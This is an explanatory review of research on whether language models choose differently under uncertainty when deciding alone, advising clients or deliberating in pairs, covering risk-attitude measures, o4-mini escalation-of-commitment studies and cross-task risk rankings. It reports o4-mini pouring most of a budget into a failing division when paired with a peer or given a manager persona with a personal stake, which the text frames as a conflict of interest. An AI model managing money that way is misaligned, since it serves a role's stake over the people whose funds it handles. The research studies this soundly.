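# Do language models choose differently alone, as advisers and in groups? Context dependence in decisions under uncertainty

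## Choices under uncertainty and the three settings in which models make them

People now use large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions as well as to write. A model may manage a budget alone, advise a saver on how much to put into shares, or settle a question by exchanging messages with other models. Many of these decisions are choices under uncertainty, in which nobody knows the outcomes of the options in advance, whether or not the odds are stated. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model chooses differently across these three settings. The answer matters to anyone who tests a model in one setting and then uses it in another.

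### Expected value and risk attitude

Decision theory breaks a choice of this kind into parts. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, a method for leading a model through a decision step by step, list the available actions, the unknown states of the world, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each pairing of action and state according to how much the decision-maker wants the result. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

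U(a) = Σ π(θ | C) · U(θ, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states θ, and π(θ | C) is the probability of each state in the light of the context C. The rational rule is to take the action with the highest total.

Someone might be offered a choice between 40 for certain and a bet with an even chance of 100 or nothing. If utility is just money, the sure option scores 40 and the bet scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. This probability-weighted average is the bet's expected value. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so they would take the bet whenever the sure offer is below 50.

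A bet with equal chances of paying 100 or nothing pays 50 on average, but a single play could pay nothing, so a person who needs 40 for tonight's rent has a good reason to take a sure 40 instead. A decision-maker's risk attitude is how far they accept or avoid spread in outcomes when average payoffs are equal. Economists usually measure it by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision-maker finds exactly as good as the bet. For this bet, a certainty equivalent of 50 means risk neutrality, a lower one means risk aversion and a higher one means risk seeking.

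One choice between the bet and a sure 40 is therefore not enough to measure a chooser's attitude to risk. Taking the 40 shows risk aversion, since the bet is worth more on average. But a mildly risk-averse chooser may still take the bet, as someone with a certainty equivalent of 45 would. Experimenters therefore vary the sure amount until the choice changes. Alternatively, they offer pairs of lotteries with the same expected value but different variance, as in one of the two question sets in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025).

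Risk aversion also has a standard mathematical form. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) values a gain of x at x^(1−σ), where σ = 0 describes a risk-neutral chooser and a positive σ a risk-averse one. If σ = 0.5 and probabilities are taken at face value, utility is the square root of money. The bet then scores half of √100, which is 5, while the sure 40 scores about 6.3, so this chooser takes the 40 and would take any sure sum above 25. A chooser with a σ of about 0.24 would be indifferent between the bet and the sure 40. The formula does not show why someone is cautious, however. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person may prefer the smaller sure sum because she dislikes the gamble or because she has little use for the larger amount, and her choice alone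 does not reveal which.

### Alone, as adviser, in a group

In the single-agent setting, a language model faces the same bet with no client or other model involved. The prompt (the text that goes into the model) describes the two options and asks for one of them. The model's answer determines the outcome, which falls on the model itself, at least nominally, or on the account it manages.

In the advisory setting, a client tells the model she has been offered the bet and asks what to do. She may add that the 40 would cover her rent, or that she can easily afford to lose. The model recommends an option, but the client decides, and any gain or loss is hers.

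In the multi-agent setting, two or more instances of a model exchange messages or respond to each other's actions before the outcome is fixed. For example, three instances might have to agree on one option. Each gives an answer, receives the other two's answers and then answers again. The input for each final answer therefore includes the group's conversation, which a model does not receive when it decides alone or acts as an adviser.

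| Setting | Who decides | Who bears the outcome | What the model has read beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | The model | The model nominally, or the account it manages | The bet and its instructions |
| Advisory | The client | The client | The bet, its instructions and what the client says about herself |
| Multi-agent | The group, under some rule of agreement | The group, or whoever it acts for | The bet, its instructions and the other members' messages or actions |

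A shift between settings may come from any of these columns, and experiments do not always change all of them at once. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human and for another AI. The gambles had an expected value of 10 tokens, an invented currency, so a sure 8 was 80% of that, the same ratio as 40 to 50. Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself, so it would gamble rather than accept 8. When it chose for a person, its certainty equivalent was 7.98, which made it almost indifferent between the gamble and a sure 8. Kimi K3 went from 9.60 to 7.76, so it leaned towards the sure 8 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 for every recipient, as expected of a model that gambles against a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 when offers are in whole tokens. The model made the decision in every condition, so the results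 show the effect of changing who receives the payoff. They leave open whether a model would recommend to a client what it would choose for her. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a test of economic rationality, had already separated single-agent from multi-agent decisions and put decisions on behalf of others in their own category.

### A choice is a frequency over runs

"The model takes the bet" is shorthand for the result of repeated sampling. A language model uses all the preceding text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer is thus a sample from a distribution that depends on the whole prompt, including the stated odds, the role given in the instructions, the client's remark about her rent, the messages from other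 models and sometimes the order of the options. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a token drawn by chance early in the reasoning can affect the final choice.

What a model chooses in a given setting is therefore a frequency over runs, where a run is one sampled response, or one sampled conversation, from a fixed prompt. Jia and colleagues put their lottery questions to each of three models 300 times to obtain a distribution of answers. In their tests of stability, Mikaelson and colleagues used a bet with the same proportions as the one above, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They set it against eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens and presented each pairing 50 times, so the offer of 8 is the sure 40 divided by five. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure amount x:

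Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)).

The curve crosses one half at x = −β₀/β₁, which is the certainty equivalent. The curve is shallow for models that switch gradually from the bet to the sure amount over several offers, and steep for most of the newest models, which switch within a single step. When a model switches that abruptly, a test at one sure amount can miss a real change. If its certainty equivalent for the bet of 100 or nothing falls from 48 when it works alone to 42 when it gives advice, it will still choose the bet over a sure 40 every time in both settings.

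Chance can also produce an apparent difference between settings where none exists. Suppose a model takes the bet in half of all runs, whatever the setting. With 50 runs in each of two settings, the gap between the observed shares has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so 60% against 50% is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 runs in each, the standard error drops to just over 2 points. In the multi-agent setting, each conversation counts as one observation, because three members who have read each other's messages do not give three independent answers.

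### When a changed choice needs explaining

A model can change its choice without being irrational, and neither option in the bet is a mistake in itself. Raman and colleagues score models against risk neutrality as an easily understood reference point, but they do not claim that it suits every circumstance. It would be irrational, for example, for a model to choose 40 over the bet and then choose the same bet over 45, if its goals were the same and it had learned nothing new.

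Advice should change with the client, so a model that consistently gives every client the same recommendation is a poor adviser. If a client writes that she would gladly swap the bet for a sure 30, a model advising her should recommend the sure 40, even if it would take the bet when working alone. Financial regulation also requires advice to suit the client. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), this means an adviser must weigh both her willingness to take risk and her capacity to bear it, which depends on factors such as her resources and how soon she needs the money.

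Models respond to what clients tell them, though perhaps too strongly. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 800 American households and changed only the client's answer to a question about willingness to take financial risk. They took both answers from a survey that questioned each person twice, two years apart. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the change.

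The direction of that response is reasonable, but its size is harder to defend, because people do not answer such questions reliably. In the survey, 41% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation. Bakshi and colleagues use these figures to calculate how much weight a change in the answer deserves, which is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's answer moves up one step on the four-step scale, the best estimate is that her underlying attitude has moved a third of a step. Giving changes in the answer only that weight would shrink the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. This assumes that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable shows how it maps attitude to advice. Some respondents had presumably changed their minds for good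 reasons, since the financial crisis of 2008 fell between the interviews.

New information is the clearest reason for a model in a group to change its choice. If one of the three models reports that the chance of winning 100 is actually 35%, the expected value of the bet drops to 35, and even a risk-neutral member should switch to the guaranteed 40. A peer that has read the same prompt and only states a preference for the 40 adds no information about the odds.

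The rule for reaching agreement can affect a member's choice as much as anything a peer says. Suppose the three models get nothing unless they agree, and one member favours the bet. Let q be the probability that holding out ends in deadlock, and assume that the member otherwise gets its way. Holding out is then worth 50 × (1 − q), which is less than the 40 from conceding when q exceeds one fifth. A risk-neutral member may therefore concede without changing its opinion of the bet.

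To find the changes in choice that need explaining, an experimenter needs a matched comparison, which varies only the setting and keeps payoffs, information and goals the same. Goals are the hardest to keep the same. If a prompt presents a client but leaves out her attitude to risk, the model is left to guess it. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that each model it tested had its own default investor profile, which shifted when the prompt assigned a persona. An adviser that assumes an unknown client is cautious may be making a sensible guess about people. Instructing the model to maximise the average payoff, both alone and as adviser, rules out that explanation. If a gap still persists over many runs, it is context dependence without an obvious justification.

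### Four views of the difference

There are four competing explanations for such gaps. The first is that the setting determines the choice. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) argue this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, based on an investment experiment in which one model acted as investor, adviser and deliberating partner. The second is that each model has a stable attitude to risk that persists when the task, the wording or the other participants change. The third is that group discussion leads models to choices they would not have made separately. Finally, sceptics argue that many of the reported shifts come from experiments in which payoffs, wording or information changed along with the setting.

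## The case that the setting decides: one model as investor, adviser and partner

Barkett and colleagues have the most direct evidence that the setting determines a model's choice, because they gave one model the same kind of problem in several roles. In August 2025 they reported 6,500 runs with o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released that April. One study tested the model alone, one as an adviser and one in a group. A fourth tested it alone again, but with a prompt that gave it a personal stake in one of the divisions it had to fund.

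They were looking for escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. A company that has spent 10 million dollars on a product cannot recover the money by spending more. Whatever happened to the first 10 million, the next million is worth spending only if it will earn more there than elsewhere. These choices are made under uncertainty, but they do not measure risk attitude, because a manager may split a budget as a hedge, or favour one division because of a forecast or out of loyalty, and we cannot tell which from the amounts alone.

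### Staw's experiment and its disputed result

The task goes back to Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a manager at a company whose income was falling. The company's directors wanted to put extra development money into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another person had chosen it. Each student then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, or the opposite had happened. Half the students saw each version. Finally, each student split a further 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

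This gives four groups, according to who made the first choice and how it turned out. If A stands for the average sum that a group gives to the division chosen first, escalation in Staw's sense is

E = [A(self, bad) − A(other, bad)] − [A(self, good) − A(other, good)].

The first bracket is the extra money that a failing division receives from people who chose it themselves. Subtracting the second removes any general preference for one's own choices, which would also appear after good results. Staw found that students gave far more to the failing division when they had chosen it, and the usual explanation is that people spend more to justify what they have already done.

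The comparison between people who chose the division themselves and people who inherited the choice matters more than the amount they invest. A large sum for a failing division is not necessarily a mistake, because a struggling product may gain the most from development money. But who chose the division does not affect what it will earn. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who chose consumer products presumably thought them the better prospect, whereas some of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other division. A student who still believes in consumer products after five bad years may fund them out of conviction rather than to save face.

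Later researchers have had mixed success reproducing the result. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) translated Staw's text into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly (p = 0.018). Responsibility for the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad results (p = 0.70), where Staw's effect should appear. Only 40 people split the money equally, which is some evidence that the unpaid participants were trying.

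Their sample was 50% larger than Staw's, but the failure to replicate his result is less decisive than the p-values suggest. With about 90 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Białek and colleagues also dropped a step of the original procedure, in which students who made the first choice wrote a short justification of it. They argued that writing a justification improves people's memory of the material and so confounds the comparison. But it may also be what makes people feel responsible for the choice, in which case the Polish participants had less reason to defend theirs.

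Other attempts had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the Polish study as failed and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported "partial support" for Staw's findings on responsibility. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it meant a financial loss and whether they had made the first investment themselves.

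The replications do not support the claim by Barkett and colleagues that Staw's conditions reliably trigger escalation in people. A model that does not escalate in this task behaves much as the Polish participants did, so this result is not good evidence that the model lacks a human weakness.

### The investor working alone

In Study 1, o4-mini divided $20 million between two divisions in each of 2,000 runs. As in Staw's design, either the model or a predecessor had made the first investment, and the results since then were good or bad. The division that had received the first investment got the following average amounts, in millions of dollars:

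| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

Good results raised the division's share by between 9 and 10 million, while responsibility changed it by about half a million at most. After bad results, the model gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself than to one someone else had chosen, which is the opposite of what Staw reported. Putting the averages into the formula gives E = (4.65 − 5.18) − (14.41 − 14.19) = −0.75 million.

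When the model had made the first investment and the results were bad, it never gave the failing division more than 8 million of the 20 million in any run. The average therefore doesn't mask a minority of runs in which the model escalated, and the model behaved very consistently on this prompt.

The task does not give the return on the next million in either division, so no one can calculate the best split. Giving a quarter of the money to the weaker division might be a sensible hedge or a waste, so one should be careful about calling the allocation rational, as Barkett and colleagues do. Study 1 supports the narrower claim that o4-mini responded strongly to results and hardly at all to who had made the first choice.

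### Adviser, partner and manager with a stake

In Study 2, the model acted as an adviser for another 2,000 runs, giving support or opposition instead of a sum of money. Across the four combinations of responsibility and results, the rates of support were 5.6%, 85.8%, 0% and 12.6%. Barkett and colleagues treat both of the first two studies as evidence of cost-benefit reasoning with little escalation.

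In Study 3, two instances of the model exchanged messages over three rounds. All 500 conversations used the combination in which Staw had found escalation, which was responsibility for the first investment followed by bad results. In 249 conversations, one model played a vice-president who decided alone after hearing from an assistant. In the other 251, the two models were peers who had to decide jointly. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 115 of the vice-president conversations (46.2%) and 249 of the peer conversations (99.2%).

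Chance cannot account for the gap between the two rates. The gap is 53 percentage points, and its standard error is about 3 points even when each conversation counts as a single observation.

Study 4 returned to a single model with no partner and no client. In 2,000 runs, the prompt described a manager who had championed a division that was now doing badly. The manager's professional identity depended on the division, and the manager was also under pressure from the organisation. The model had 50 million dollars to allocate and gave the failing division 68.95% of it on average. In 97.45% of runs, the division received at least 60%, which Barkett and colleagues label high or very high escalation. It received less than 40% in only 12 runs.

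### The argument for context

Barkett and colleagues conclude from these results that escalation in language models depends on social and organisational context and is not inherent in the model. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because o4-mini's behaviour when working alone barely overlapped with its behaviour in the other two settings. When it worked alone after making a bad investment, it never gave the failing division more than 40% of the money. In peer discussion it escalated almost every time, and with a personal stake it gave the division less than 40% in only 0.6% of runs.

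The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in all four studies. Unless the sampling software changed, the differences in its choices must have come from the text it read. A fixed level of escalation in o4-mini cannot explain both a maximum of 40% in one study and an average of 69% in another. Its choices were often highly regular within each prompt and changed when the prompt did, so the differences between studies do not require the model to be erratic.

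A discussion might have this effect because once one partner has argued for rescuing the division, that argument is part of the input to everything both models write afterwards. If the reply agrees and adds a reason, the input to the next message contains two arguments for rescue. A model working alone also reads its own earlier reasoning, but it receives no messages that it is expected to answer and accommodate. A description of a manager whose reputation rests on a project might also affect the choice, because it resembles many accounts of managers who defended such projects, and the model learned to continue text of that kind. Barkett and colleagues suggest that identity-relevant information may affect how a model processes the decision, but their experiments do not test how either effect arises.

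If the conclusion is right, a bank that tested o4-mini with the prompts of Study 1 would find that it made disciplined investment decisions. The bank might then use two copies of the model as a committee, or give it a detailed professional persona. Barkett and colleagues warn that escalation may appear in these conditions, so a simple audit under standard conditions would miss it. They consider this especially dangerous because developers often regard rich background and collaboration as improvements.

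### Whether the adviser was rational

The evidence from the advisory setting is weaker than its grouping with Study 1 implies. "Support" could mean support for putting more money into the original division, or for whatever plan the decision-maker proposed. Under the first meaning, an adviser who follows results should rarely support more investment after bad results and usually support it after good ones, regardless of who made the first investment. Two of the four support rates should therefore be high. Only one is, so the adviser withheld support in at least 87% of runs in one of the two conditions with a successful division.

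The other meaning of the plan doesn't justify the adviser's answers either. If the plan was to move money out of the original division, support should be high after bad results and low after good ones, which again means two high rates and two low ones. However the four conditions are paired, the one with 85.8% support is matched with a condition that had the same results but a different history of responsibility, where support was at most 12.6%. The gap is at least 73 percentage points, whereas Study 1 found a difference of only about half a million dollars out of $20 million for the same comparison.

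So either responsibility strongly affected the model's advice, or the wording of the conditions changed what support meant. A strong effect of responsibility would strengthen the view that setting decides the choice, since responsibility had hardly mattered when the model was the investor, but it would contradict the claim that Study 2 shows cost-benefit logic. If the wording changed what support meant, the rates can't be compared. Either way, a rate of support can't be converted into a share of 20 million dollars, so Study 2 does not establish whether o4-mini recommends what it would choose for itself.

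### The numbers from the peer discussions

The claim about groups rests mainly on Study 3, whose published figures are inconsistent. The results table gives the average share of the budget that went to consumer products as 0.462 with a single decider and 0.992 between peers. These are exactly the escalation rates, written as decimals. Their average, weighted by the number of conversations, is 0.728, but the same table and the text give the overall average share as 0.487.

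An escalation rate counts conversations and a budget share measures money, so the two would match to three decimal places in both conditions only if almost every conversation gave one division the whole budget. The other figures rule that out. Barkett and colleagues report an average gap of 12.70 million dollars between the two divisions, with a standard deviation of 7.54 million. These figures and the overall share of 0.487, with its standard deviation of 0.369, fit a budget of almost exactly 20 million dollars. The overall share and the gap therefore seem to come from the same data, while the two shares listed by condition seem not to.

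The consistent figures also don't fit a definition of "escalation" as giving most of the money to consumer products. If consumer products received 48.7% of 20 million on average, industrial products received about 0.52 million more. The average gap of 12.70 million combines leads in both directions. For industrial leads to outweigh consumer leads by 0.52 million, they must contribute (12.70 + 0.52) / 2 = 6.61 million to the average. No lead can exceed 20 million, so industrial products must have led in at least 6.61 / 20, or 33%, of conversations. But if escalation meant giving most of the money to consumer products, the overall rate of 72.8% would leave only 27.2% of conversations in which industrial products could have led.

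The paper must therefore have defined escalation differently. The least damaging explanation is that the failing division was sometimes consumer products and sometimes industrial products, and that the researchers counted a conversation as escalation when most of the money went to whichever had failed. If so, the average share of money given to consumer products doesn't measure escalation, someone copied the rates into the wrong column of the table, and the figures of 46.2% and 99.2% remain valid.

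Barkett and colleagues' description of their significance test raises the possibility that their result is backwards. They write that, if hierarchy made no difference, about 68 conversations would be expected to escalate in each condition. By their own count, 364 of the 500 conversations escalated, so the expected number is about 182 in each, and 68 is the number expected not to escalate. This may be a slip in the wording. But if someone reversed the labels in the data, peers escalated in only 2 of 251 conversations and pairs with a single decider in 134 of 249, which would mean that discussion between equals protects against escalation.

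The test doesn't distinguish between these readings. It compares how often two outcomes occur in two conditions, so its value of 174.77 is the same whichever outcome is called escalation. The paper's discussion describes the decisions in Studies 1 to 3 as rational and refers to systematic withdrawal from weak options, which would suit the reversed labels, but it also calls the 99.2% rate perhaps the most concerning result for real-world use. Since the abstract, results and discussion all repeat that rate, a slip in the wording is the more likely explanation. The allocations from the 500 conversations, listed by condition and by failing division, would show which reading is correct.

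Even with the labels as published, Study 3 compares two kinds of pair and has no condition in which one model answers the same prompt alone. The difference between 46.2% and 99.2% is therefore evidence about the rule for reaching a decision, and may have little to do with the number of models. Joint responsibility could make each peer reluctant to oppose a proposal, or the prompt for peers could have described their positions differently. The claim that discussion raised escalation from zero relies on the zero from Study 1, which used different instructions.

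### What the personal stake changed

Study 4's figures do not contradict each other in this way, and its effect is large. The researchers tested the average share of 68.95% against a neutral split of 50%, but half the budget is already a lot to give a failing division. The share in Study 4 is almost three times the 23% that the model gave its own failed choice in Study 1.

Many of the answers were also identical. The median share and the lower quartile, the value that a quarter of the runs do not exceed, were both 64.61%. The upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%. At least a quarter of the runs must therefore have given 64.61%, or 32.3 million dollars, and at least another quarter 83.60%, or 41.8 million. Repeating the prompt 2,000 times shows precisely how o4-mini responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond if someone reworded the manager's story, gave her a different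 career or named the divisions in another order.

Barkett and colleagues go further and attribute about 44% of the variance in escalation to the identity-based framing. Their test cannot support this, because every run used that framing. They sorted the shares into four bands and compared the counts with an even split. The 44% measures how far the counts depart from that split, which there was no reason to expect, since the lowest band spans 0 to 40% and the next only 20 percentage points. Estimating the effect of identity would require otherwise identical runs in which the manager had no attachment to the division.

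The large share also does not have to come from the money already spent. If the manager in the prompt would lose status when the division closes, keeping it open is in her interest, even if it is bad for the company. A model that plays her faithfully might then fund the division without any regard for past spending. Economists would call this a conflict of interest between a manager and her employer. It is worrying in a model that manages someone else's money, but it is a different fault from escalation of commitment and needs a different remedy, because telling the model to ignore past spending would not remove a stake in the outcome.

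The prompt also combined several pressures, and evidence from people offers little guidance on which of them matters. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of a study on ways to reduce escalation, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. The researchers kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible. When they did not find the expected effects of accountability, meaning that people know they will have to justify their decisions, they ran a second experiment with a stronger version of it.

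Study 4 also complicates the claim that the setting decides. The model worked alone, as in Study 1, with no client or partner, yet its choice moved from under a quarter of the budget to more than two thirds. Barkett and colleagues can fairly count this as evidence that context matters, if context includes everything in the prompt, but it is evidence against the narrower idea that the differences come from working alone, advising or deliberating. If a change of story can move the choice this far within one setting, it could also do so when the setting changes at the same time.

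### Four studies or one comparison

The title of investor, adviser or partner is only one of the things that changed from study to study.

| Study | Role of the model | Runs | Measure | Comparison within the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investor | 2,000 | Division of 20 million dollars | Responsibility and results |
| 2 | Adviser | 2,000 | Support or opposition | Responsibility and results |
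| 3 | One of two partners | 500 | Escalation or none | Single decider or peers |
| 4 | Investor with a personal stake | 2,000 | Division of 50 million dollars | None |

The design holds most other things constant only within a row. The headline claim, that the model is disciplined alone and escalates with others or under pressure, rests on comparisons between rows. It therefore assumes that differences in instructions, budgets and scoring did not matter, and Study 4 gives good reason to doubt this for instructions.

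The studies also define escalation differently. Study 1 compares a failing division that the model chose with one that it inherited, and Staw's argument depends on this comparison. Studies 3 and 4 have no inherited division, and they count a large allocation to a failing division as escalation, whatever the reason for it. Two peers might have agreed that the failing division needed the money more, even if a predecessor had chosen it. Without an inherited division for comparison, the 99.2% in Study 3 cannot show that earlier commitment caused the decision. The 99.2% and the zero in Study 1 are evidence about the same tendency only if both studies measure the same thing.

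*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) had already applied a simpler form of Staw's comparison to language models. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that a different one would have been better, then rates on an eleven-point percentage scale how strongly it intends to change the decision. One version of the prompt attributes the decision to the model and the other to an independent actor. A weaker intention to change the model's own decision indicates escalation. This test appeared ten months before the work that Barkett and colleagues call the first investigation of escalation in language models. It covers only the single-agent setting. Giving the same two versions to an adviser and to a pair of peers would separate commitment to a past choice from a general willingness to fund failing projects.

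Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their investments were hypothetical, their groups had only two members, and their main analysis relied on a single model, o4-mini. The reliance on one model matters especially for a claim about language models in general. The models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested differed in how they responded to a change of beneficiary, so models may well also differ in how they respond to a partner or a personal stake. o4-mini was also more than a year old when the newest of those models appeared.

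All the figures in the four studies are also compatible with stable dispositions. A disposition could be a tendency to do what the character in the prompt would do, or to agree with a partner who has spoken first, rather than to invest a fixed share of the budget. Either tendency could persist across many tasks while producing opposite allocations. To rule this out, Barkett and colleagues would have needed to show that o4-mini's behaviour in one context does not predict its behaviour in others. They measured only one model, so they could not check whether the models that are most cautious alone are also the most cautious with others.

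## The case that models have stable attitudes to risk

Testing whether a cautious model stays cautious requires several models and more than one situation. Three studies from 2026 meet both requirements, and each focuses on one kind of change, either in the task, in who else is involved or in the wording. Together they are the best evidence that a model has its own attitude to risk, whatever it is asked to do.

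### From perceived danger to decision

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models from six companies and 100 people three different tasks: flying a drone across a windy grid, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing a portfolio among three assets. The models always worked alone, with no client to advise and no partner.

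A model may rush a patient into treatment because it thinks the patient is gravely ill, or because it is cautious even about patients it thinks are only moderately ill. Only the second reason reflects an attitude to risk. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues recorded both a danger rating from 0 to 100 and a decision in every trial. They sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For patients, the categories were the levels of a hospital urgency scale on which level 1 means immediate life-saving treatment. For portfolios, the category depended mainly on the share in the most volatile asset. For the drone, it depended on how often the model moved up or down, rather than towards the goal, while wind was acting on the drone.

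Each model completed 100 trials per task under varying conditions. For every model and task, the researchers then fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how the probabilities of the five categories change with the danger rating:

Pr(Y ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ − βx)), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

Here Y is the category chosen, x is the rating divided by 100, the θₖ are the cut-offs between neighbouring categories, and β measures how strongly the decision responds to the rating. The estimated β was negative for every model in every task, so decisions became more cautious as perceived danger rose.

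The fitted probabilities give an average category E(x) for each rating. Sun and colleagues summarise a model's risk attitude as the area under this curve,

A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

which lies between 1 and 5 and is larger for bolder models. Suppose a model chooses category 4 whenever it rates the danger below 50 and category 2 above that. Its area is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A model that keeps choosing category 4 until its rating reaches 75 has an area of 3.5, so it counts as bolder.

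### The same order in three tasks

A summary like this means little if the model responds differently to repeats of the same situation. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated each fixed condition 30 times. They measured how much the danger ratings varied, as a percentage of their mean, and how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar. The table gives averages over the three tasks, followed by each model's rank in each task, where 1 is the most cautious.

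| Model | Variation in ratings (%) | Most common decision (%) | Drone rank | Triage rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0 | 95.3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 88.0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2 | 96.3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 87.7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1 | 80.3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the models were consistent. Qwen3 Max's high variation came largely from the drone task, where its danger ratings varied by 51.6%. Grok 4's decisions were the least consistent, especially in triage, where it made its most common choice only 66% of the time.

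The most impressive result is that all six models rank in the same order in triage as in investment, which would happen by chance once in 720 times if the rankings were unrelated. Sun and colleagues' headline statistic is a Kendall's W of 1.00 across the three tasks, on a scale from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement. That figure excludes Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the ranks in the table give a W of about 0.62. By the usual approximation, unrelated rankings would produce a value that high about one time in ten.

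Excluding a model because it breaks the pattern inflates the agreement, but chance is still a poor explanation for the agreement that remains. If the three rankings were random, the probability that some five of the six models would keep the same order in all three is at most 6 in 14,400. The exclusion matters more to someone who has to choose a model. One of the six, Grok 4, reversed its position completely, so anyone who had tested it only on decisions about patients would have expected it to pilot a drone very cautiously. Its inconsistent decisions might have been a warning sign, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

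There is also some doubt about what the drone task measures. The start and goal lie in the same row, and according to the prompt, the wind pushes the drone horizontally, along that row. Yet the index of caution counts moves up and down as corrections for the wind. These moves can take the drone around a wall, but they can't undo a push along the row. The model also rated the danger after the flight, when it had read a summary of its collisions and remaining battery, so the rating could not have guided the decisions it is supposed to explain. These problems weaken Grok 4's reversal as evidence against stable attitudes, and they make it odd that the other five models kept their order in this task.

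This could be because each model uses the rating scale in its own way. The regression compares models at equal ratings, but two models may give the same rating to different levels of danger. Suppose two models treat every patient identically, switching from category 4 to category 2 at the same degree of illness. If one rates that degree 50 and the other rates it 75, their areas are 3 and 3.5, and the second looks bolder even though both made the same decisions. A model that gives high ratings everywhere would look bold in all three tasks. Comparing the models' decisions under identical conditions, without the ratings, would show how much of the order remains.

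A strict test of risk attitude also needs options with equal average payoffs. The triage task penalised undertreatment more heavily than overtreatment, so sending a doubtful case forward could be the choice with the lower expected penalty. The investment task comes closer because the simulation used the same expected logarithmic return for all three assets, although the models had to judge this from 60 steps of past prices.

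Even a genuine ranking shows only how cautious models are relative to each other, which isn't enough to predict what they will decide. Sun and colleagues found that the models fell within a narrow range compared with the people, so a difference of several ranks may be small in practice. The ranking by β, which describes how sharply a model reacts to danger, did not carry over between tasks. Only a model's boldness relative to other models appears to be stable, and all the evidence for that comes from models working alone.

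### Poker against copies and against rivals

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em and varied who they played with. In this form of poker, each player holds two private cards and bets before and after the dealer reveals shared cards. The first three shared cards are called the flop. In each hand, two players must make small forced bets, called blinds, of 5 and 10 chips. Everyone else can fold without betting any chips.

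The researchers measured each model's participation and proactiveness. Participation is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts chips in before the flop. Proactiveness is the share in which it raises before the flop, so that other players must put in more chips to stay in. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands at a table of six copies of itself, and another 30 at a table with the five other models.

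The models differed widely when each played among copies of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between about 18% and 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. These gaps were larger than each model's variation from session to session.

When the opponents changed, four of the six models showed no significant change on either measure. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, entered and raised more often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already among the most cautious, did both less often. These changes made the models' styles differ more in mixed groups.

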